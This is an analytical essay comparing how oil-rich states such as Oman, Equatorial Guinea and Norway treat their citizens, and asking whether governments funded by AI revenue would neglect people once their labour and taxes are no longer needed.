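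Finally, the best experiments introduce a tax, while a country that came to live on AI revenue would be removing one. People who have paid taxes all their lives might keep the habit of demanding something in return. The closest example is Uganda's abolition of the graduated tax, after which, Martin reports, local observers commonly thought citizens became less engaged. But the tax ended everywhere at once, so there were no taxed districts left to compare. In her games, players who started with the tax game demanded almost as much from Leaders in the grant game that followed, but they played both in the same three-hour session.

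## Why do some states that live on rents still serve their people?

Oil states have both provided for their people and neglected them, and scholars have predicted each outcome. Rentier state theorists such as Beblawi and Luciani expected a ruler with plenty of oil to buy loyalty with free schools, hospitals and other benefits. Most scholars who build formal models expected him to keep the money for himself and a small circle, because he gains little from a healthier workforce and educated people may organise against him.

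### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman, on the Arabian Peninsula, with Equatorial Guinea, in central Africa. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades took power, and both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Oman built public services quickly, while Equatorial Guinea built little apart from its security services, and President Teodoro Obiang's entourage kept the oil money.

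Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Infant mortality counts deaths before the age of one, while child mortality usually counts deaths before the age of five, and the two labels seem to have been swapped. The figures for Oman nearly match the infant rates of 156.9 and 9.5 in the World Bank's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman*, and the 2010 figure for Equatorial Guinea matches the under-five rate of 109.4 in UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea*. The table compares the two countries on the same basis, taking the other figures from the World Bank's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* and UNICEF's *Oman*.

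| Deaths per 1,000 live births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Infants, 1982 | 71.5 | 129.1 |
| Infants, 1995 | 19.6 | 115.9 |
| Infants, 2010 | 9.5 | 75.1 |
| Infants, 2023 | 8.4 | 49.1 |
| Children under five, 2010 | 11.7 | 109.4 |
| Children under five, 2024 | 10.3 | 68.0 |

In 2010 an infant in Equatorial Guinea was about eight times as likely to die as one in Oman, not twelve times as the mismatched figures suggest. The World Bank's infant figures for Equatorial Guinea start in 1982, so they can't be used to check the figure of 263 for 1971.

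Oman also had a long head start. It began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the mid-1990s. Over Oman's first 28 years as an exporter, its infant death rate fell by 90 percent, from 186.7 to 19.6. Equatorial Guinea's rate fell by 58 percent in the 28 years after 1995, compared with 10 percent in the 13 years before. Vaccines and foreign aid may explain some of that improvement, but even there, oil does not seem to have made things worse for infants.

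### The revolt in Oman

Oil money did little for Omanis at first. Sultan Said, who ruled until 1970, hated debt and stalled most of the few schools and clinics he had started. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they had educated its people. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

A rebellion had begun in 1965 in the southern region of Dhofar. The rebels complained mainly that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew and its neighbours prospered. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country. A second group then began organising in the north. When it attacked the army there in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers overthrew his father, Sultan Said.

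Qaboos started building schools and clinics within days. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose by another 70 percent in 1972. Qaboos also spent heavily on the army, which had defeated the rebels by 1976.

In the earlier example, oil made a ruler facing revolt spend more on public goods because he had more to lose. Eibl and Hertog add that oil makes such spending easier to afford. A poor ruler who hires more soldiers has less left for schools, and taxing the rich to pay for both could turn them against him. Qaboos could pay for both with oil money.

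The best evidence of his motives comes from British diplomatic records, in which he and the diplomats agree that Oman needed development to prevent a revolution. The British role also makes the case unusual, because a ruler without foreign advisers pressing for schools might have relied on the army alone. The budgets and school numbers show the change of policy much more clearly than the mortality figures do. Infant deaths were already falling by about 7 per 1,000 births a year in the 1960s, and fell only slightly faster, by about 8 a year, in the 1970s. The early figures must be rough, since a country with 13 clinics can't have recorded many deaths.

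The left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but Oman's government kept providing the services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents a cause to unite around. When protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs.

### Threats in other countries

To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog used expert ratings of how seriously organised movements had threatened governments around the world. For each threatened country, they combined unthreatened ones into a composite whose schooling or health had followed the same path before the threat, then compared the two over the next 15 years. They distinguished movements that wanted to take over the central government from separatist movements, which better national schools would probably not satisfy. The average effects below are from the tables in *From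 Rents to Welfare*.

| | Oil states, takeover threat | Oil states, separatists | Other states, takeover threat | Other states, separatists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrolment (percentage points) | +15.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| Primary school enrolment (percentage points) | +9.7 | −8.9 | −5.9 | +11.5 |
| Equal access to health care (scale of 0 to 4) | +0.25 | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
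| Equal access to education (scale of 0 to 4) | +0.22 | +0.36 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Threatened countries in the secondary school estimate | 9 | 4 | 13 | 6 |

Only oil states facing a takeover threat improved on every measure. Their 15-point rise in secondary enrolment is large, but it comes from only nine countries. Some other results don't fit the theory. For example, equal access to education rose more in oil states with separatists than in those facing a takeover threat. The effect also seems to depend on what the movement wanted. Eibl and Hertog found it for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for the smaller group of religious and fascist ones.

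Repression increased after every type of threat, in oil states and elsewhere. The researchers could not test whether oil rulers who face no threat treat their people worse than rulers without oil.

Most earlier studies had found that resource wealth was bad for health and education, but many of them compared oil states with other countries of the same income. Suppose a country has an income of $2,000 per person and 40 percent of its teenagers in school. It then finds oil, which raises its income to $10,000 and enrolment to 55 percent. If countries that reached $10,000 without oil have 75 percent of their teenagers in school, such a study would conclude that oil had reduced enrolment by 20 points, even though oil had raised enrolment by 15.

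Comparing countries with their own past avoids this mistake. Brock Smith did this in *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013) for countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. Education levels rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened. Rents may therefore make a government less answerable to its people even as those people become healthier and better educated.

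### How many supporters a ruler needs

In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain differences between governments by the number of people each ruler has to please. In their "selectorate theory", the selectorate is everyone who could help choose the leader, and the winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A directly elected president needs about half the voters. A prime minister may need only a quarter, since half the votes in half the districts can be enough. A military ruler may need a few hundred officers.

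Suppose a government has $100 million, which it can hand to its supporters or spend on clean water worth $50 to every inhabitant. If it depends on 1,000 officers, it can give them $100,000 each, and they will prefer the cash. Split among 5 million voters, the same money comes to only $20 each, so they will prefer the water. Neither government needs to care about anyone but its supporters, but the water reaches everyone. On this theory, Norway's oil money pays for public services because its governments need millions of votes, while Obiang needs only a small entourage.

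A small coalition is also more loyal. An officer who helps a rival take power may lose his $100,000 if the new ruler prefers other officers. That risk grows with the number of possible replacements. Leaders with small coalitions are vulnerable at first, but after five years their risk of losing office in a given month is less than a sixth of what it was in the first month. In democracies the risk hardly changes.

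A ruler who fears a revolution can provide more public goods, or he can suppress what people need to organise, such as a free press, the right to meet and easy communication. Suppression also harms business. If it cut output by a fifth, the ruler in the earlier example would lose 3.6 of the 18 he collected in tax. If he had an oil income of 100 and no longer taxed people, he would lose nothing. If he had the oil and still taxed them, he would lose the same 3.6, but this would be only 3 percent of his income. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expect rulers with small coalitions and plenty of oil or aid to choose suppression. They develop the formal model in a companion article, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*.

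Oman appears to contradict this, since Qaboos had oil and responded to a revolt with schools and clinics. The clinics can be reconciled with the theory because they do little to help people organise. Qaboos could provide them while allowing no political parties, and the rise in repression that Eibl and Hertog found suggests that other rulers also combined services with political control. The schools are harder to reconcile, since education can help people organise, as Said feared.

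The evidence on survival in office is fairly strong. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with about half the risk of losing power for leaders with small coalitions, but made no visible difference for leaders with large ones. However, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured coalition size by adding up four features of a regime, including whether civilians run it and whether parties compete, rather than by counting supporters. This is close to a measure of democracy, so their results cannot show that the number of supporters matters separately from elections and parties.

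### Elites who fear redistribution

Oil may also affect whether rich people support a coup against a democracy. Dunning's *Crude Democracy* argues that oil makes them less afraid of redistribution, but weighs this against an opposite effect, which is that oil gives them more to seize if they take power. In the table's made-up example, their gain from a coup is the tax they would avoid plus the oil money they would capture.

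| | Tax avoided | Oil money captured | Total gain from a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal country without oil | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Unequal country with oil | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| More equal country without oil | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| More equal country with oil | 0 | 15 | 15 |

If the risks of a coup are equivalent to a loss of 30, the elite in the unequal country will attempt one if the country has no oil, but not if it has oil. In the more equal country, voters would not have taken much from the rich anyway, so oil mainly makes power more valuable. In his endorsement of *Crude Democracy*, Ross summarises the argument as being that dependence on oil may foster democracy where inequality is high and hinder it where inequality is low.

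Dunning's main example is Venezuela, which remained a democracy in the 1960s and 1970s while coups ended many other South American democracies. Its oil revenue collapsed in the 1980s, and its democracy became less stable. He found a similar pattern in Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador. But during the oil boom of the 2000s, Hugo Chávez concentrated power in the presidency. Oil may have made rich Venezuelans less afraid of democracy without protecting it from an elected president.

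In *The Democratic Effect of Rents*, a chapter of the book, even Dunning estimates that oil promotes authoritarian rule overall in a country with average characteristics. His theory also cannot explain Norway. Because Norway is fairly equal, the theory predicts that oil would mainly have increased the incentive to seize power.

### Norway

Norway had an elected parliament from 1814, and from 1884 its governments needed parliament's support. All men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913. Companies found the first big oil field in 1969. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised the finance ministry, points out that by then the country had an effective civil service with little corruption, working courts and an active press. He finds it hard to judge how far countries without these advantages could copy Norway.

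Norway's parliament created the oil fund in 1990, and the government made its first deposit in 1996. The fund invests the money abroad. Spending it all at home could drive up wages and prices and put other exporters out of business. Parliament has to approve any withdrawal.

Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule that withdrawals from the oil fund should, over time, match the return they expect it to earn after inflation. They put that return at 4 percent at first and have used 3 percent since 2017. They may withdraw more in a recession and less in a boom. At 3 percent, Norway's 2025 petroleum income of 664 billion kroner allows only about 20 billion in extra spending a year, though that spending can continue indefinitely. A party that wins an election during an oil boom therefore gains little extra money to hand out, which in Dunning's terms makes power less worth seizing.

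The rule is a political guideline, and a majority in parliament could drop it. It survives because the main parties accept it and voters can see when a government breaks it. An autocrat could announce the same rule, but nobody could make him follow it. Several other countries have oil funds, but not necessarily the institutions that protect Norway's.

Norwegians also still pay high ordinary taxes, so voters fund most of what they get from the government. That could change slowly, because the rule allows larger withdrawals as the fund grows.

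### Does earlier democracy protect a country?

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested whether countries that are already democratic escape the political effects of oil. They studied 12 developing countries, so Norway was not among them. Like Eibl and Hertog, they compared each country with an artificial twin built from other countries' data. On average, democracy scores ended up 8 percent lower than the twins'. India and Colombia, the only two countries with strongly democratic institutions before the discoveries, showed no effect distinguishable from chance.

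Masi and Ricciuti studied the year when oil discoveries peaked, which could come long after the first find. They suggest that rulers who expect fewer discoveries will try harder to keep rivals away from the remaining oil, unless democratic institutions stop them. This argument differs from the claim that oil frees rulers from the need to tax. They could repeat the test for only six countries when they used the first big discovery instead.

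Some of the artificial twins are also doubtful. Brazil's discoveries peaked in 1975, and its twin was 83 percent Portugal, where a revolution had ended a dictatorship the year before. The twin became democratic sooner than Brazil did, and the method attributes that difference to oil. When Masi and Ricciuti left Portugal out, oil appeared to have helped Brazil instead of harming it. Vietnam's twin was more than a third Bulgaria, which became a democracy after communism collapsed in eastern Europe, but Vietnam's Communist Party might well have stayed in power even without oil.

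The result for India is not very informative either, because resource rents were only about 2 percent of its GDP in the years before the peak. Colombia is a better test because its rents were nearly 7 percent of GDP. Its democracy score fell behind its twin's, but the gap was too small to rule out chance. The study's results are consistent with Prichard and colleagues' finding that non-tax revenue has no clear effect on whether democracies survive, but they add only two democracies to the evidence.

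### Institutions, taxes or fear

Norway had strong institutions and also kept its taxes, so we can't tell from its history which mattered more. In the model of a ruling majority, voters who abolish taxes still fund public goods because they benefit from them. If that is right, Norway's institutions would be enough without the taxes. Alaska is closer to a test of this because it has no state income tax and pays its residents a dividend from its oil wealth, though Alaskans still pay federal taxes. A country without taxes would also have little to fall back on if its rents dried up, as Venezuela's did.

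Oman shows that a government can provide good basic services without high taxes or competitive elections. Equatorial Guinea also had neither, but it seems never to have faced a mass movement like Oman's. Its president has faced plots, including a failed one by foreign mercenaries in 2004, but a ruler can deal with plotters by paying his guards well. Fear of revolt is the most plausible reason Oman's government served its people better, though British pressure and Oman's head start also contributed.

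Fear of revolt is less dependable than an election, because a ruler responds to it only when he thinks the people might win. It also gives him no reason to let them examine his accounts or replace him. Omanis got schools and clinics after 1970, but they could not vote the Sultan out. If a later ruler cut those services, their main remedy would be another revolt, which might be hopeless against machines that could watch and police the population.

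## Would income from AI affect governments as oil income does?

In The Intelligence Curse (April 2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people once machines can do most work. They accept that such fear gave Omanis a welfare state. But a ruler who gives way under threat can return to repression later, and they expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to let him detect an uprising early and defeat it. They also argue that a government funded by AI would have the same motives as an oil state and even fewer restraints.

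### From automated work to weaker rights

Drago and Laine argue that once an AI system does a job better and more cheaply than a person, firms that still employ people lose business to firms that don't. Wages shrink, and so do the taxes on wages and on what workers buy. The money goes instead to companies that build or use AI and to the owners of what AI needs, such as land, energy and chips. Governments then turn to taxing companies, and schools become an expense that no longer raises future tax receipts. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that parents without wages can't pay for the school.

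They write that the curse is taking hold when a country's revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo than like the OECD average. This is a poor warning sign, because it would flag Norway, whose people are among the best served in the world.

Drago and Laine think governments look after people because people bring in money and because they can affect who holds power. Automation directly removes the first reason. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues discuss the second in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), where they distinguish what people do deliberately to steer a government, such as voting, from the influence they have because the state can't run without them. They suspect that the influence people have from being needed matters more, and that we overlook it because no state has ever done without people.

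The chapter on states covers taxes, security forces and the law. Police and soldiers come from the population, so a government that treats people too badly risks a mutiny, and an individual officer can refuse to shoot. People also write, interpret and apply the law. If machines took over much of that work, the law might become too complicated for citizens to use without a machine's help.

This could happen without anyone planning a takeover. Ministers adopt AI because it is cheaper and more consistent than human staff, and because rival states are adopting it. Crime may fall, services may improve, and elections may continue as before. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments would risk less by taking rights away, because citizens would have less to withhold in response.

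This made-up example shows how much less costly it could be. Each government has revenue of 100 a year and cancels an election. People respond with a three-month general strike, which stops their own tax payments and any production that depends on them.

| | Yearly revenue that stops during the strike | Yearly revenue that continues | Lost in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| State living on ordinary taxes | 100 | 0 | 25 |
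| Oil state, oil workers join the strike | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Oil state, oil workers stay at work | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| State living on automated production | 10 | 90 | 2.5 |

If cancelling the election is worth 5 to the ruler, he will do it only in the last case. Iran's oil workers cut off much of the government's income when they joined the strikes against the Shah in late 1978, but an automated factory would have no workers who could strike.

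The example ignores the cost of repression and assumes that people would strike. Even a ruler who needs workers may survive their anger, because human police can refuse orders but often obey them. Belarusians marched and went on strike in huge numbers after the disputed 2020 election, but Alexander Lukashenko stayed in office because his security forces remained loyal.

### How people live in oil states

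Some of the alarm about AI is based on a mistaken picture of oil states. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that depend on oil and claims that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens have free public schools and hospitals. Most Venezuelans did fall into poverty in the past decade, but this happened as the country's oil income collapsed.

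Drago and Laine make the more careful claim that states living on rents sometimes build large safety nets but in many cases leave most people in abject poverty. Their main example of neglect is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. But unmined minerals bring in no revenue, so they can't free a government from needing its citizens' taxes. Decades of war are a more obvious reason for Congo's poverty.

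The Gulf monarchies are a better guide to a world in which the economy hardly needs citizens' work. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work there and have few rights, while citizens get public jobs and services. The people whose labour matters most to the economy therefore get the least from the state. But citizens have other kinds of power. The government can't easily deport them, and in Saudi Arabia they staff the army and police.

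*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, suggests that Gulf-type autocracies might prove the most stable after large-scale automation. Elites would provide basic services to secure their position, and would enjoy some of the popular support that has helped democracies. If that is right, the danger is that people would be comfortable but powerless, which poverty figures would not show.

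### Would AI make people less productive?

Oil adds to a government's income without making its people less productive. In the earlier model of a ruler who cares only about money, a windfall left his spending on public goods unchanged, but a large fall in people's output nearly ended it. AI could bring both at once, which would weaken the ruler's motive to invest in people more than oil does.

That motive could weaken well before machines replace anyone. A child who starts school in 2026 will probably look for a first full-time job around 2040. A finance minister who expects machines to be doing most jobs by then has less reason to count on the taxes that child would pay. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to reason similarly and stop investing in skills that machines may soon have.

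However, AI could also make people more productive. If it doubled what they produced at every level of public spending, the ruler in the model would spend 36 on public goods instead of 9. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how AI that matches humans at all kinds of thinking might change government. It says that some economists expect new jobs to appear, but that it is highly uncertain whether there would be enough. This matters for the investment argument, which fails if people working with AI remain worth educating, however much tax the AI companies pay.

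### Does the income last, and who buys?

Oil runs out, or customers switch to other energy, so rulers who depend on it have a reason to prepare for losing that income. Drago and Laine think this pressure explains why Saudi Arabia is building up other industries, and they link that effort to its attempts to reform its treatment of women. They expect no such pressure on a government funded by AI, because AI doesn't run out and keeps improving.

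Critics have replied that an oilfield keeps most of its value whatever its owner does, while an AI company has to spend heavily just to keep up with its rivals, so its profits might disappear even if its machines kept working. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) also considers this possibility in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay about a worst case that he treats as a tail risk. If anyone could develop and run capable AI cheaply, the leading companies would lose much of their market power.

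If AI were cheap and nobody earned large rents from it, a government would have little AI profit to collect and could hardly become a rentier state. But cheap AI could put people out of work just as expensive AI could. Although they would pay less for what AI produced, the government would lose their income tax and its financial reason to educate them.

Oil exporters sell mostly to foreigners, so their income depends little on whether their own citizens can afford to buy anything. AI companies sell to businesses at home as well as abroad, and many of those businesses sell to households. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of the American economy, so one might expect AI companies to want ordinary people to have money.

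AI companies as a group might want households to have money to spend, but each would prefer the others to pay for it. Suppose a company pays an extra dollar in tax, the government gives it to households, and they spend 10 cents of it on that company's products. If half of that is profit, the company gets 5 cents back for its dollar. Drago and Laine add that companies, governments and very rich people could increasingly trade energy, computing and robots with one another and need ordinary customers less.

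Most countries would import AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models Britain as one of them. In the model, firms pay licence fees to the foreign owners of AI and deduct them from their taxable profits, so the ordinary corporate tax reaches almost none of the AI profit. Such a government would lose taxes on work without gaining a rent to replace them. It would resemble an oil importer more than Saudi Arabia, and would have to keep taxing whatever its residents still earned, owned or bought.

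### Companies as the taxpayers who matter

Governments of oil-exporting countries have mostly controlled their oil since the 1970s, whereas AI belongs to companies, so a government that wanted the income would have to get it from them. Carvalho expects income tax receipts to fall just as more people need welfare payments, so the government would have to "strike a deal" with the AI industry to raise taxes on companies and capital. In return, the industry would gain considerable power over what the government spends the money on.

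Bates and Lien described much the same bargain between rulers and merchants who could move their goods. An AI company can move its profits to a country with lower taxes. Carvalho thinks the leading companies might also be able to cut off a whole country's access to their systems, which would have the same effect as a national strike. The companies would presumably want reliable courts and plenty of electricity, but would have no obvious reason to ask for primary schools. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for taxing AI but acknowledges that lobbying could weaken such taxes while governments are still designing them, and that companies might relocate.

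Governments would have some power over the companies too. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and Carvalho expects AI companies to seek public money, exemptions from planning and energy rules, and protection against foreign spies trying to steal their models. A government could threaten to withhold any of these. It could also threaten to seize the company, as oil states seized oil companies in the 1970s. But unlike an oilfield, which produces the same oil after a seizure, an AI system soon falls behind its competitors if the people who improve it leave.

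Carvalho and von Knebel disagree about whether AI wealth can move. Carvalho expects AI companies to shift their profits abroad easily, while von Knebel treats the computing power and data behind AI as more like oil, which stays where it is. Von Knebel draws on research suggesting that rich people tolerate democracy more readily when they can move their wealth, because voters then can't tax it very heavily. If AI wealth has to stay in the country, voters could get more money from it, but its owners would have more reason to want to end elections.

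### Automated armies and officials

In his review, von Knebel links the spread of the vote to governments' need for mass armies, and he expects drones to reduce that need. But citizens might get drones too. He cites a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside government within about twenty years. A government would then have good reason to keep its people content, though terrorists and criminal gangs could get the same weapons.

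Oil states still need officials to carry out their orders, but governments that use AI might need fewer. Suppose a minister wants to stop pension payments in a district that voted for the opposition. Today hundreds of clerks might have to cooperate, and any of them could delay the order or leak it. Bullock and colleagues describe "artificial bureaucrats", AI systems that could use judgement across a wide range of government work. If such systems ran the pension office, the minister might need only the few people who controlled them to cooperate. Bullock and colleagues consider this centralisation of control perhaps the most important way officials using AI could do harm. They also doubt that machines would reliably be as loyal to the public as governments have expected human officials to be.

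Drago and Laine borrow the phrase "despotic Leviathan" from Bullock and colleagues for a state that can watch and control everyone. Bullock and colleagues are equally concerned about the opposite, an "absent Leviathan", in which companies, citizens and criminals gain more from AI than the government does and it can no longer keep order. For example, people could use AI to hide income behind complicated financial arrangements faster than tax officials could untangle them.

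If AI made it harder for a government to see who earned what, it would weaken the state in a way that oil rarely has. Medieval kings often had to consult their subjects because they couldn't tell what people produced, and a government in a similar position might have to bargain again. But it would bargain with whoever held the income, which might not include people without work.

### Voters and pensioners

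The most natural reply to Drago and Laine is that citizens would still have the vote. Democracies already spend enormous sums on voters who pay little tax. Law & Liberty's *America's Transfer State* points out that the largest transfers in the United States go to the elderly, most of whom have no job and so pay no tax on wages. Their turnout is high, at 71 percent among people over 75 in 2020, compared with slightly more than half among the youngest voters.

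Voting power may not be the only reason they haven't. The IMF's *Understanding the Social State* (2022), an article by the economist Emmanuel Saez, argues that people are social beings who care about inequality and act together in families, workplaces and nations. Hunter-gatherers supported the young, the sick and the old, and Saez sees modern welfare states as doing the same on a larger scale. The investment argument also can't explain why governments pay for the care of people with severe disabilities, many of whom will never earn a taxable wage.

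Pensioners differ from people whom machines have replaced. They paid taxes when they worked, and many believe they have earned their pensions. They still pay tax on what they buy and own. Most importantly, they have powerful allies among people who still work. A 40-year-old nurse expects to grow old, and she may have to support her parents if the state doesn't. If the government cancelled elections and stopped paying pensions, she could join a strike that put pressure on it. Pensioners would lose that ally if machines replaced her too.

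The example of pensioners shows that people don't have to be productive for a government to look after them, as long as it must win their votes. But we can't infer from this whether a government would keep holding fair elections if it needed nobody's work, because pensioners have never had to defend elections on their own.

The record of democracies with oil has the same limitation. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's study of oil discoveries and conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the intelligence curse. But the two established democracies in that study, India and Colombia, still needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. No democracy has yet received a windfall while also ceasing to need its people in all three roles.

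Democracies have time to act, an advantage that these comparisons leave out. While machines are only beginning to replace workers, people can still withhold their labour, and they could use that power to secure a share of AI revenue or better checks on the police. Irwin and colleagues argue for passing AI taxes early for this reason, before governments lose the incentive. A later parliament could repeal such laws, and Carvalho expects economic and political elites to try to undo reforms such as public education once they no longer depend on other people's work. But repealing a popular programme is harder than never starting it, as long as voters can still remove a government.

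### Cheaper services and cheaper policing

AI might also make public services so cheap that governments would provide them even with little reason to. Bullock and colleagues expect it to make a wide range of government work cheaper and better. Their example is the American tax authority, whose current software automatically starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for it to handle. This has led to high audit rates for black single mothers in particular. More capable systems could take account of people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

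Cheaper tools help only if officials use them. Bullock and colleagues also describe a fraud-detection system that correctly identified fake firms for a tax department, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

A ruler who doesn't answer to voters would compare the cost of services with the cost of force. Suppose he can keep a restless town quiet with either a clinic that costs 20 or extra police who cost 15. He chooses the police. If AI cuts the cost of the clinic to 2, he builds the clinic. But if AI also cuts the cost of policing to 1, he chooses the police again. Under a ruler who wants people's support or has some concern for them, AI could make them much healthier without improving their rights.

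### Can a generous country keep up with its rivals?

Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, and that an incentive doesn't guarantee an outcome. In another essay in The Intelligence Curse, they argue that competition between states decides the outcome in the long run. For example, they say that in ancient warfare bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots had bronze weapons, and this elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more widely spread.

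The example supports the claim about armies better than the claim about revenue. Even for armies the link is weak, since Assyria equipped its soldiers with iron and remained an autocratic empire.

Competition between countries has recently favoured those that treat people well, because educated and fairly free populations have made states rich. Von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent. He also reports that democracies have tended to win their wars and to use information better than central planners. AI might remove these advantages, because it could do the inventing and fighting that people do now and help autocrats process information centrally. Von Knebel adds that modern democracy is too recent for anyone to be sure what has sustained it.

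Suppose that money spent on people no longer makes a country stronger. Drago and Laine fear that any state that pays its citizens an income from AI taxes could fall behind states that invest the money in more AI. How far behind would depend on the share of its revenue it pays out. Imagine a country that would grow by 20 percent a year if it invested all its revenue, and whose growth falls in proportion to the share it spends on people. If it spends 40 percent on them, it grows by 12 percent a year, and after twenty years a rival that started at the same size and spent nothing on its people has an economy about four times as large. If it spends 4 percent, it grows by 19.2 percent a year, and the rival's economy is only about 14 percent larger after twenty years.

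If a government's revenue grew tenfold and services cost the same as before, the share it spent on citizens could fall from 40 percent to 4 percent without anyone getting less. This is the strongest argument that abundance would solve the problem. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point, and that people with no power should worry about any arrangement, however comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. If housing and food prices rose as fast as the economy grew, looking after people would still take up a large part of the budget, and a government that did so would be at a serious disadvantage against its rivals.

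## Could AI bring in enough revenue to replace taxes on people?

A government whose revenue grew tenfold could look after everyone with a small part of its budget. But AI could make a country much richer without making its government richer. When a machine takes over a job, the treasury loses the tax on the worker's wages. How much it recovers depends on who ends up with the money that used to pay those wages and how heavily the government taxes them.

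OpenAI warns in a policy paper that payroll tax revenue will fall as AI replaces workers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. The company calls on governments to tax automated labour and the returns that AI brings to owners of capital, even though it would have to pay more.

### The tax on one job

In their RAND study of federal revenue, Price and Suresh built their scenarios around whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge a monopoly price or only what the AI costs to run. They applied these scenarios to a hypothetical economy in which AI replaces all human labour, and to a transition in which it replaces 10 percent of workers.

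A hypothetical example shows why the price matters. A firm spends $100,000 a year on an accountant, and the government collects $30,000 of that in income and payroll taxes. Then an AI system that costs $10,000 a year to run becomes able to do the accountant's work.

| Dollars a year | Accountant does the job | AI at a monopoly price | AI at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm pays | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
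| Tax on wages | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| AI company's profit | 0 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Tax on that profit at 21 percent | 0 | 18,900 | 0 |
| Left for the firm or its customers | 0 | 0 | 90,000 |

A monopolist can charge about as much as the accountant cost, because the firm has no cheaper alternative. The government then loses $30,000 in tax on wages and gains $18,900 from the 21 percent federal corporate tax. If several companies sell equally good AI, they undercut one another until the price is close to $10,000. The firm's competitors save money too, so most of the $90,000 goes to customers through lower prices, and there is almost no profit to tax.

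Tax revenue also depends on what customers do with their savings. If they spend the $90,000 on restaurant meals and home repairs, the money becomes somebody's pay, and the government recovers $27,000 at the same tax rate. If machines also cook the meals and do the repairs at cost, it recovers very little. Cheap AI is therefore much less of a problem for the treasury if displaced workers find new jobs. Even then, Price and Suresh found that the budget shock would be equivalent to that of a recession, presumably because people pay little tax while looking for work.

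Price and Suresh estimate that the government would have to roughly double corporate tax rates to match its rates on labour. In the example, it would need 33 percent of the AI company's profit to recover the accountant's $30,000. If the AI replaced a lawyer who cost the same to employ but paid $40,000 in tax, the government would need 44 percent, slightly more than double the present rate of 21 percent. Many companies pay less than that rate because they claim deductions or move profits abroad.

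If AI permanently replaced a tenth of workers at every level of pay, the federal government would lose about a tenth of its taxes on labour, or roughly 7 percent of all its revenue. The loss would be larger if that tenth were mainly lawyers, programmers and managers, because well-paid office workers supply a large part of federal revenue.

Price and Suresh also warn that very cheap AI could push prices down across the economy, so that federal revenue fell in dollars even though the country produced as much as before. The fall in dollars would overstate the loss, because the government would also pay less for what it buys, but its debts would stay the same in dollars. Suppose it collects 100 and pays 20 of that in interest, leaving 80. If prices and revenue both fall by a fifth, it has 60 left after interest, which buys what 75 used to buy.

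### Four scenarios for the federal budget

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reaches a more optimistic result. It adds four scenarios for AI's effects to the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent thirty years later. In all four, debt ends up lower than forecast but still higher than today.

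| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year (points) | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 0 | None | – | 175 |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 126 |
| Workers lose jobs, and new jobs appear | 0.5 | 2 percent | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 126 |
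| Capital takes all the gains | 1.0 | 6 percent | Owners in the richest fifth | 126 |

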